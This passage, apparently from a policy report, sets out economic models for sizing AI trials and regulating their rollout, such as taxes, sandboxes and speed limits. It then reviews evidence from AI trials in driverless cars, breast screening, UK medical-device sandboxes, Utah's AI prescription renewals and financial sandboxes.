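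If the expected benefits of the system exceed its expected harms, the planner releases it to everyone at once. Otherwise each trial user brings an expected loss, which the planner accepts only for the sake of the information. The size of the trial then depends on a *benefit-cost ratio*, $\Lambda$. This is the expected later gain from the information, per member of the population, divided by the expected loss from one more user today. The planner should add users until the next one's expected loss equals the value of the extra chance of learning, which gives

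$$m^* = \kappa\left(\alpha\Lambda\,\frac{N}{\kappa}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}},$$

or $\kappa$ if the formula gives more.

Suppose the population is one million and the planner's ratio is 0.02. The information is then worth 20,000 times the expected loss from one user, and the best trial has $100{,}000 \times (0.5 \times 0.02 \times 10)^2 = 1{,}000$ people. The table compares other sizes, with values in units of one user's expected loss.

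| People in the trial | Chance of information | Expected value of information | Expected loss in the trial | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 632 | 100 | 532 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 20% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 6,250 | 25% | 5,000 | 6,250 | −1,250 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 20,000 | 100,000 | −80,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 20,000 | 1,000,000 | −980,000 |

The best trial has a 10% chance of producing information, so the planner will probably learn nothing from it. It is still worth running, because it puts only 1,000 people at risk for a 10% chance of informing a decision that affects a million.

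The best trial size depends heavily on $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were 0.2, the best trial would have about 1,800 people and a 45% chance of producing information. If it were 0.8, much closer to the proportional learning that Gans assumes, the best trial would have about ten people and a less than 0.1% chance of producing information. The model also has no set-up costs, so the planner always tests on somebody. In the main example, a fixed cost of more than 1,000 units would outweigh the benefit of even the best trial.

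### Why a developer tests on more people

A developer with a ratio of 0.05 would choose a trial of 6,250 people, which the table shows is worse for society than no trial.

The developer's ratio is higher because the developer counts only the harm it suffers itself and, Guerreiro and colleagues assume, is more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. Both factors lower the loss it expects from each trial user and raise the profit it expects from a later release. A developer that suffered none of the external harm would skip the trial and sell to everybody. Guerreiro and colleagues say people once found it implausible that a firm would limit a release to learn about risks to society, but now cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of a firm doing so.

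The developer and the planner also disagree after the trial if the results suggest moderate harm, because the developer wants to release a system that the planner would withdraw. They disagree more if users overlook harm to themselves, as a student might if she enjoys finishing her homework faster. Users who recognise such harm pay less for the product, which gives the developer a reason to care about it, but the developer can charge the full price if users don't notice.

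### Why taxes miss the right size

When a firm harms others, economists usually recommend a *Pigouvian tax*, which charges the firm for the damage. If the developer and the regulator agreed about the risks, a charge equal to the actual damage would lead the developer to choose the right trial and the right release.

That charge fails if the developer is too optimistic. Suppose each user brings in revenue of 1. The regulator expects each user to cause damage of 3 to other people, but the developer expects only 0.5. The developer therefore expects to keep 0.5 per user after paying for the damage, so it releases the system to everyone. If the regulator is right, the developer is charged only after the harm has occurred, and it may owe more than it can pay.

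A regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. This works well after the trial, because the regulator can set the tax at zero for a system it wants released and take all the revenue from one it wants withdrawn. But it doesn't produce a trial of the right size, because the number of people a developer wants to test on depends on what results it privately expects.

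Suppose a second developer expects the same loss per trial user as the first but less profit from a later release, so its ratio is 0.03 and it would test on 2,250 people. A tax that made each user 2.5 times as costly would cut the first developer's trial to the ideal 1,000 people, but the second's to 360. The regulator can't solve this by asking developers what they believe, because the correct tax is higher for optimists, so they would pretend to be pessimists.

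Taxes do better in other settings. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) models two competing technologies with uncertain harms. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, taxes set in advance, without restrictions, achieve the best outcome in that model. Their own model differs in that developers hold private beliefs that the regulator can't observe.

### A trial, then approval or withdrawal

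Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer their two-stage rule, under which the regulator requires a trial where one is needed and then approves or withdraws the technology. If the expected harms exceed the expected benefits, the regulator caps the number of trial users at a level it calculates from society's benefit-cost ratio.

In the example the maximum is 1,000. Both developers would like to test on more people, so both test on exactly 1,000, and the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe. In the model this achieves the best possible outcome, even when a developer can't pay for all the damage. This result depends on no developer being more pessimistic than society. A very cautious developer might test on fewer than 1,000 people, and a maximum could not make it test on more.

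The rule also relies on being able to withdraw the system. Guerreiro and colleagues give the later period no weight if release is irreversible, so learning has no value and the regulator either allows the system or forbids it. That seems too strong, because in Gans's model a planner who can't withdraw AI from its first users can still decide whether to extend it to everyone else, which is often enough reason for a partial trial.

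### Taxing sectors or closing them

The two-stage rule applies to one system and one population. With many sectors, a regulator also has to influence which adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman compare their planner's adoption path with the choices of private firms, which count only the damage they bear themselves. They write this private damage as $\gamma_i$ and the damage to society as $\delta_i$, both as multiples of the sector's output.

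In the numerical example, a firm weighs only the square root of the damage to society, so a firm in a sector with a damage of 4 acts as if it were 2. The mildest sector, with a damage of 1, still adopts in about year 18. After that, firms adopt much earlier than the planner would. At 2.6% growth, 92% of sectors have adopted by year 30, compared with 29% under the planner's rule.

A separate tax for each sector would correct this. Before any disaster, a firm using the new technology would pay

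$$\tau_i = \mu\lambda\eta_i\,\frac{\delta_i-\gamma_i}{\rho-g_N}\,Q_N$$

a year. As in the adoption condition, $\mu\lambda\eta_i$ is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck with the technology. The rest is the present value of the damage that the firm ignores. For the sector with a damage of 4, the tax in year 30 would be about 19% of its output with the new technology. The gain from switching would be only about 16% of that output, so the firm would wait. By year 40 the tax would have fallen to about 12% and the gain would have risen to 21%, enough for the firm to adopt in the same year as the planner would choose.

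The tax falls because people become less afraid of a disaster, but growth in the technology pushes it up. In the long run the tax disappears only if the disaster's arrival rate (5% here), which determines how fast people learn, is higher than the technology's growth rate (2.6%).

A government may not know enough to set a different tax for every sector, but a single tax for all can't change the order in which sectors adopt. For example, a social media platform might suffer damage equal to its own output, while society as a whole suffered five times as much. A factory might suffer damage of twice its output, with no harm to anyone else. The planner would let the factory adopt in about year 29 and the platform in about year 43. Left alone, the platform would adopt in year 18, before the factory.

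A uniform tax raises the technology's cost equally for both, so the platform still goes first. Any uniform tax high enough to delay the platform until year 43 would delay the factory even longer. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a uniform tax can produce the best path only if the sectors where adoption is worse for society are also those where it is worse for firms. They show in their appendix that if the two orders are exactly opposite, the best uniform tax keeps every sector from adopting until a certain date and then lets them all adopt together.

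Their "regulatory sandbox" does better in the example. The government leaves sectors alone if their damage to society is below three times output, and bars all others from using the technology until year 43. The factory then adopts in year 29 and the platform in year 43, as the planner would want.

This rule usually won't match the planner's choice so closely, but Acemoglu and Lensman prove that if every firm ignores some of the damage, some combination of threshold and date always improves on leaving firms alone. When the firm in the closed sector that would have adopted first becomes just willing to switch, society still expects to lose from the switch, so a slightly longer ban must help. A ban that lasts too long does harm, because it also holds back sectors where the technology has become worth using. Combining a sandbox with a uniform tax is better than using either alone, because the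 tax can slow down firms in the open sectors.

The regulator can set the date in advance only because learning in this model doesn't depend on the open sectors. If the regulator hopes to learn from those sectors, it should let the date depend on what happens in them.

### A hard limit on a developer who knows more

When a regulator waits for results, the developer may see them first. Koh and Sanguanmoo proposed a fixed limit in 2024 to address this problem. It has the best *worst case*, meaning that no other rule does better when the developer's private learning turns out as badly for society as it could.

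In an invented example, a technology used at scale $l$ yields a gain of $l$ for both the developer and society if it is safe, and does $l^2$ of harm to society if it is not. The developer bears a quarter of that harm. Both the developer and the regulator are 80% sure that the technology is safe. Society's expected payoff is $0.8l - 0.2l^2$, which peaks at 0.8 when the scale is 2. The developer's expected payoff peaks at a scale of 8, where society's expected loss is 6.4.

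Now suppose a good result in a private test makes the developer 90% sure, which raises its preferred scale to 18. Even on the developer's new estimate, the best scale for society is only 4.5, and at 18 society would lose 16.2. The test therefore leaves society worse off, even though what the developer learned from it is true.

A limit of 2 prevents this. If the developer hears bad news before reaching the limit and stops, society gains, because it bears more of the harm and would also have wanted to stop. If the developer becomes more confident, it still can't go beyond the limit. Society can therefore expect at least 0.8, whatever the developer learns.

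Koh and Sanguanmoo prove a general version of this. Their best rule has a fixed entry fee, a hard quota, and no further charge for expanding up to that quota, so that the developer's decision to stop depends on what it has learned rather than on its tax bill. A charge for each step could make it abandon a technology when society would want it to continue. (The example leaves out the entry fee, which would change the quota if the regulator valued the revenue.)

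Without a quota, a developer can stay just confident enough to continue, and in some examples society's losses then have no limit. A constant tax on each step may not prevent this, because the developer may just need a little more confidence to go on. A tax that rises steeply enough does prevent it, and a hard quota is the extreme form of such a tax.

These results assume that expansion can't be reversed, that people learn only by expanding, and that the developer always wants to expand at least as far as the regulator would with the same information. The regulator should change the quota only when its own beliefs change. In the example, a regulator that became 90% sure the technology was safe, and expected to learn nothing more, would raise the quota from 2 to 4.5.

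### From a quota to a speed limit

A quota limits how far a developer can expand but not how quickly. A company could reach a limit of 10,000 users within a week, long before anyone could observe a gradual loss of skill.

Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore added time in their 2026 model, which combines learning by doing and learning by waiting. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, then makes that path the developer's maximum. They call this an *adaptive speed limit* because the maximum for each date depends on what the regulator has learned by then.

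They prove that this rule has the best worst-case outcome across all the ways the developer might learn and all the preferences they consider. Society does at least as well as if the regulator had run the technology itself. A developer that knows more may go slower than the limit, which benefits society because it keeps open the choice to stop.

They also prove that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only one of the rules with this guarantee that the regulator will never have a reason to abandon. This matters because companies plan around what they expect regulators to do later, and they may ignore the threat of a penalty that the regulator would rather not impose when the time comes.

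The assumptions are again demanding. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the technology is either good at every scale or bad at every scale, and that its use can never shrink. They also assume that the developer knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, and that the regulator can see how widely the technology is used and stop its spread at the limit. The last assumption is reasonable for a system that runs on one company's servers, but much less so for a model that anyone can download. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

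The speed limit suits uses that are hard to withdraw, where the regulator's main power is to stop further growth. The two-stage rule from Guerreiro and colleagues suits uses that the regulator can stop completely after a bad trial.

### What regulators can learn from companies

A regulator that changes a limit only when it learns something needs a source of information. Companies know most about their products, but Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, find that a regulator can learn less by consulting several rivals than by consulting one.

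In their model, a regulator decides whether to allow an innovation that could make an existing market better or worse. Each firm has its own version, and the firm with the best version takes the whole market. The firms know how good all the versions are, but they can only advise the regulator and can't prove what they say.

A new entrant earns nothing if the regulator refuses, so it recommends approval whenever it would win the market, even if its product would be harmful. The regulator therefore learns nothing about quality from its advice. The incumbent already earns money from the existing product and recommends the innovation only if approval would increase its profits. The regulator can trust this recommendation. But the incumbent keeps quiet about good innovations that would let a rival take its market, and there are more of these when it has more rivals.

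Suppose each firm's version has an independent 50% chance of being better than the existing product, and the regulator refuses approval unless someone persuades it otherwise. The calculation then gives:

| Number of firms | Chance that at least one version is an improvement | Chance that the regulator approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

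With ten firms, a better product is almost certainly available, but society will probably not get it. If there are enough firms, the regulator may approve the innovation by default because it expects the winner to be good. More competition then makes the regulator less likely to hear about a harmful innovation.

Callander and Li give the example of FM radio. In the 1930s the incumbent, RCA, told American regulators that FM broadcasts would interfere with AM radio and television. Nobody could test these fears, but regulators cited them when they restricted FM, and the public went without the better technology for more than a decade.

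One partial remedy is to let the incumbent sell the innovation alone for a limited time before rivals may enter. The incumbent may then recommend the new product even though it will eventually lose the market. If it values each year's profit at 80% of the previous year's, five years of protection would persuade it to recommend the new product when that product is at least 49% more profitable than the old one. But the regulator can't know the right length of protection because it doesn't know how good the products are.

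A trial, where possible, is a better solution because the regulator can use the results to check what companies tell it. Callander and Li say that their model doesn't apply when small-scale experiments are possible or when firms can provide hard evidence. But they warn that trials can miss effects on society as a whole. Their example is the painkiller OxyContin, which passed its clinical trials before its use became an epidemic. For harms like that, regulators may still depend on what companies choose to tell them.

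### Regulators with their own interests

All these rules assume that the regulator wants what is best for society. In *Judged in Hindsight*, Malladi models a regulator that expects others to judge its decisions after the results are known. Such a regulator may delay or limit approval even when it isn't waiting for new information, and may support sandboxes that don't speed up learning. A trial is therefore weak evidence that anyone intends to learn from it.

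A successful trial may also make later restrictions harder to impose. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between policymakers and a new industry that becomes an interest group as it grows. A regulator that withdraws a product after a trial with 1,000 users may upset one company, but after a trial with 100,000 it may also face an organised industry. The formula for the size of the first trial leaves out this reason to keep it small.

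### Several sectors and uncertain estimates

None of these models fully shows which sectors should try the technology first and how widely. Acemoglu and Lensman's model has many sectors, but nobody in it learns from using the technology. The models by Gans, by Guerreiro and colleagues, and by Koh and Sanguanmoo include learning from use, but they measure use as a single quantity, such as the number of users. They therefore treat a thousand users in schools the same as a thousand in banks, although society would learn different things from each.

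That omission can change the answer. In the main example of trial size, the information was worth 20,000 units to the sector where the trial took place. Suppose it also settled whether to open a second sector, where it was worth another 40,000 units. The benefit-cost ratio would triple to 0.06, and the best trial would grow from 1,000 people to 9,000. The developer's choice of 6,250, which was far too large when only one sector mattered, would now be too small. The developer would have no reason to run a larger trial if other companies served the second sector.

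Regulators may also lack the knowledge that these rules require. To set a sector's tax, a government needs to know the damage to society, how much of that damage firms already take into account, the chance of getting stuck with the technology and the probability of a disaster. Closing sectors requires less knowledge, because the government only has to sort them into two groups and choose a date. A two-stage rule requires an estimate of how quickly people learn from a trial, which a regulator might not have until it has run several.

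Overestimating the benefit-cost ratio does more harm than underestimating it by the same factor. In the one-sector example, where the ratio is 0.02, a regulator that estimated it at 0.04 would allow 4,000 people into the trial and lose the entire expected gain. A regulator that estimated it at 0.01 would allow 250 people and still get three-quarters of the gain. If the trial can be enlarged later, a regulator unsure of the ratio should start with the smaller number.

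## What have AI trials in transport, medicine and finance found?

California introduced driverless cars in small steps, which is roughly the best policy in the models when a regulator is unsure of the risks. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

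In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise, which General Motors controlled, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. Cruise could use up to 30 cars, in only part of the city, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles an hour. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, charge for rides throughout the city at all hours. The city's fire department had complained that the cars got in its crews' way. Eight days after the vote, following a collision between a Cruise car and a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

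On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after most crashes, and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and that the video Cruise showed it ended when the car first stopped. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play all of it to regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted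 filing a false report in a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding its driverless taxis the following month.

California could stop the trial quickly once it knew what had happened, but it depended on Cruise for that information, and Cruise's cars stayed on the road for another three weeks. Earlier testing under limits on hours and speed had not exposed the fault, because it appeared only in an unusual kind of crash.

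The DMV suspended only Cruise. Waymo used different software, so Cruise's failure was weak evidence about Waymo's cars. In March 2024, the commission let Waymo expand to Los Angeles.

### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

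| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

*Crash counts worked out from Waymo's published reductions. The last column is a rough 95% range that treats the human crash rate as exactly known.*

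The range for serious crashes is wide because Waymo had only three. Even so, the human figure would have to be more than six times too high before chance could explain the remaining difference.

The comparison could be unfair in several ways. Police never hear about many minor crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes or crashes that set off airbags, which probably makes its record look slightly worse than it should.

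The human group includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. It is the right group for estimating what happens when Waymo replaces average driving, but a sober, attentive driver in a new car would crash less often than this group does. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate that driver's crash rate. The comparison adjusts for where the cars drive but not for the time of day.

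Waymo analyses its own safety record, and the Cruise case is a reason to treat that with caution. However, federal rules require Waymo to report these crashes, it publishes the data behind its figures, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. Its results have also changed little as the fleet has grown. An earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. After nearly five times as many miles, the figures were 93% and 96%.

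When California suspended Cruise, regulators had much less evidence than they have now. A study published in 2024 covered Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. At today's estimate of the human rate, human drivers would have had only one or two serious crashes over that distance, so the study could not have shown whether Waymo had fewer. The state had to decide about expansion before it could answer that question, which was its most important one. Deaths alone are still too rare for a firm comparison.

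The benefits differ between cities and kinds of crash. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 90% below the human rate, but in Los Angeles it was only 65% below. Waymo's own rates in the two cities were similar, and most of the gap arises because the estimated human rate is far higher in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives. The reduction in rear-end crashes was only 48%, and they now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

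None of these cities gets much snow, and the human figures exclude freeways, where Waymo began offering public rides in November 2025. The 95% figure is therefore less useful to a regulator in a snowy city, or to one deciding about freeways, than its size suggests.

### Failures that cause no crash

Some of Waymo's faults don't show up in crash counts. In October 2025 federal regulators opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. By late November the school district in Austin had recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, some after Waymo had changed the software to prevent it. Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 cars in December, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

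Nobody was hurt in the Austin cases, so they don't affect the table. They still matter, because a child may be crossing the road in front of a stopped bus. This danger did not show up in crash data from millions of miles of driving. People found it by looking at recordings from cameras on the buses.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service. Cars with the same software can all freeze at once, whereas a human driver who freezes at a dark traffic light blocks only one junction. Regulators can learn almost nothing about this risk from a crash rate per mile, because it measures each car separately.

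Some failures involve collisions. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software on about 1,200 cars after some had hit gates and chains. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and federal regulators opened another investigation. Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 to under 6 miles an hour before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. The investigation can be justified despite Waymo's low crash rate, because a car that is much safer than average may still drive too fast near a school.

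### Randomised trials in medicine

Passengers choose to ride in driverless taxis, so researchers have to construct a comparison group afterwards. In medicine, researchers can often assign the technology at random, which means the groups with and without it differ only by chance at the start.

Sweden's MASAI trial tested AI in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. More than 105,000 women received either this double reading or a reading supported by AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

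Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0). They also made 44% fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms was not significantly higher.

Screening can find tumours that would never have caused trouble, so detecting more cancers is not always good. A better test of safety is the number of *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings, either because the screening missed them or because they grew quickly. Counting them took two more years, and the results were published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the results showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a margin the researchers had set in advance.

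The Swedish trial included a safety check after 80,000 women had taken part. It used the technology in practice from the start, compared it with ordinary care, and ran long enough to detect the most important harm. Its results may not hold elsewhere, and the British government announced its own trial in 2025, with almost 700,000 women, instead of relying on the Swedish one.

The trial at Penda's clinics in Nairobi, described earlier, was faster because it measured clinicians' errors instead of waiting for patients' outcomes. Independent physicians who rated a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

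Penda also improved the results without a better model, by having managers coach clinicians to act on the most serious warnings. After the coaching, about 20% of visits ended with one of these warnings unresolved, compared with about 40% in the group that never saw the warnings. Another clinic that bought the same software but didn't coach its clinicians might gain much less.

### The AI Airlock

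The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock, mainly to find out whether its rules for medical devices work for AI. The first round ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and led to four case studies in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The products MHRA selected included a Philips system that writes the conclusions of radiology reports and software from Newton's Tree that monitors hospitals' AI tools for declines in performance. According to Digital Health's *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox*, the round showed that AI products need monitoring after launch to detect changes in performance and users who rely on them too much.

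The second round ran until March 2026. As MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) explains, it received 51 applications and chose seven products:

- TORTUS, which listens to consultations and drafts notes
- a tool from NHS England that summarises patients' records when they leave hospital
- Numan's chatbot and monitoring system for weight loss
- Eye2Gene, which helps identify genetic eye diseases
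- DeepX AI, which sorts skin lesions by their risk of cancer
- two systems, from Panakeia and Octopath, that examine tissue slides for cancer

Four of the seven took part only in simulations, where experts discussed how the product would behave and how the rules would apply. Such discussions can reveal a gap in the rules, but not how often a product harms patients.

The most informative numbers came from TORTUS, software meant to document what people say in consultations. Without active safeguards, about 39% of its notes from real consultations included something outside that purpose. With safeguards on, 20% still did, and a disclaimer did not prevent it. Such content matters legally as well as medically, because software that begins to influence a diagnosis may need stricter approval than software that takes notes.

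One safeguard against users manipulating the system worked well in artificial tests but made no significant difference in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate it. A second safeguard, which removed invented content, worked in both settings. A regulator who saw only the artificial tests would have approved of both equally.

Experts at the workshops also worried that people who rarely find errors may stop looking for them. The TORTUS system had a precision score of 0.989, or roughly one error in a hundred. The MHRA concluded that human oversight can weaken over a product's life, so a company should not treat it as a fixed protection. Some experts wanted a lower error rate, while clinicians admitted that they couldn't guarantee 99% accuracy in their own notes.

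MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* acknowledges that the participating companies and public bodies did all the testing and analysis themselves. MHRA helped choose the questions and methods. The results are useful for finding problems with the rules, but they are weaker evidence that a product is safe. An independent evaluation found that participants were satisfied with the programme and mainly wanted MHRA to turn its findings into clearer guidance. The evaluation did not measure whether patients were better off.

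The MHRA has passed the findings to a national commission on AI in healthcare and recommended new guidance, including on which updates a company may make without another assessment. The government has funded a third phase for three years from April 2026.

On 23 November 2026 MHRA and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on treatments, opened a further sandbox round for mental health. They will study how to evaluate products such as AI therapy tools, and have invited companies to apply. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research suggesting that 37% of adults have already used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. The sandbox therefore comes after widespread adoption, and many of the chatbots people use may not count as medical devices.

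### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah went further than Britain by letting a company plan to have AI act without a doctor's approval. In January 2026 the state agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, but according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived the requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

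The system may not issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or renew addictive drugs. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), it began with 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and a doctor was to review its output for the first 250 patients. After that, Doctronic would check 10% of cases, and later a random sample. Even if there were no serious errors in the first 250 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be above 1%, so that result alone can't justify removing the doctor.

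The early results of Utah's AI prescription refill pilot measure how often doctors agreed with the system. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor didn't agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

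The system recommended renewal for about 72 of every 100 requests. The first doctor accepted about 66 of these recommendations, and about two were supported by neither doctor. Doctors thought the system had been too cautious in about nine of the other 28 requests.

The 97% figure favors the system because the second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with it, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the second doctor had reviewed every recommendation, they might have doubted some that the first accepted. However, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which suggests that much of the disagreement was ordinary difference of opinion.

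A larger problem is that the doctors judged each case from the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewing doctor might not know to ask either. The American College of Physicians objected that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Agreement between the doctor and the AI cannot show how many of these chances they both missed.

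The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The state has since arranged an independent evaluation, which should show whether they were too lenient.

Doctors may also agree with AI because they fear that a jury would blame them for overruling it. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Without AI, 56% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 73% did, but this fell to 49% when they also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. If so, trials of AI would record agreement in some cases where doctors had doubts.

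About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the system's disagreements with the company's doctors as posing anywhere from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible weaknesses, though the office thought they were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because the plan left most measures of benefit to later phases.

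The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it had taken effect, and in April it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill and called the agreement "a controlled test". The state kept the pilot running but removed one drug, clarified who was liable, improved the rules on medical records, and set up a working group with the board.

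The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. Utah nevertheless approved three more in October 2026, for acne prescriptions, refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot will have three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026).

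A first prescription requires a diagnosis, which a renewal does not, so results from renewals are little evidence of how well AI would handle first prescriptions. Utah therefore has reason to run a separate trial for acne, but it chose to widen the range of uses before it knew how AI would perform at renewals without a doctor.

### Finance

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its regulatory sandbox in 2016. It lets firms test new financial products under supervision on real customers, usually in small numbers and for a limited time. The FCA has since added two schemes for AI. The Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power and data for early experiments. AI Live Testing helps firms that are ready to use AI in the market assess it under real conditions. Its first participants, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander.

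The FCA (2026) reports that 37% of recent applications to its innovation services involved AI, up from 31% in 2025, and that 64% of proposed products had a retail element. Preliminary research suggests that about 71% of the firms that have taken part in the sandbox were still active in September 2026. These figures don't show how many customers lost money, received bad advice or missed out on a loan they should have had.

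The best-known study of the sandbox, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also measures its effect on firms. Because firms entered in successive groups, the study compares those already in the sandbox with those yet to enter, which is better than comparing them with firms that never applied. Entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15% and its probability of raising any by about 50%. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

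There is evidence that regulatory sandboxes help young firms raise funding in two ways. Investors can learn things from the regulator's supervision of a firm that they couldn't easily find out for themselves, and the sandbox lowers the firm's cost of dealing with regulation. Both benefits matter because a promising product needs funding to be of use to anyone.

But investors fund firms they expect to be profitable, and harm to other people may not reduce a firm's profits. Suppose two lenders each raise £10 million after leaving the sandbox. One has a fair model, while the other wrongly refuses one applicant in 20 without losing much business. Both would be equally successful by the study's measure. Firms could even raise more capital if a sandbox were too lenient, because lax rules cost less to follow.

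None of this is evidence that the FCA's sandbox harms consumers. A supervised test could well prevent harm if staff notice a fault while a product has only a few hundred customers. To find out whether the sandbox harms or protects consumers, someone would have to compare complaints, losses or wrongful refusals among customers of sandbox firms and customers of similar firms outside it.

Hong Kong is now trying systems that act more independently. Its monetary authority started a sandbox for generative AI in 2024, with 15 uses in the first round. In August 2026 the territory's four financial regulators chose 36 uses for an expanded version that focuses on AI agents. *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox* (Cheng, 2026) reports that 30 financial institutions and 27 technology companies will test them in areas such as risk management, fraud prevention and customer service.

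The trial is too recent to have produced results. Because it covers so many uses, the regulators could learn which kinds of task suit an agent, provided the institutions record failures in the same way. Customers will complain when an agent wrongly blocks a payment as fraud, but an agent's misjudgment of a bank's risks may go unnoticed until the next financial crisis.

### Why the evidence differs

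The amount of evidence in each sector depends more on whether somebody was already counting the harm before AI arrived, and has little to do with how cautious the regulator was.

| Trial | Main measure | Comparison | Who did the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Crashes and injuries | Human drivers in the same areas | Waymo, from public data |
| Swedish breast screening | Cancers found and missed | Women assigned by lot to ordinary screening | Academic researchers |
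| AI Airlock | Faults in products and gaps in rules | Varied by product | Participants, then MHRA |
| Utah renewals | Agreement with doctors | The doctors' own decisions | Doctronic, with an independent review under way |
| FCA sandbox | Capital raised and firms' survival | Firms that entered later | Academic economists |

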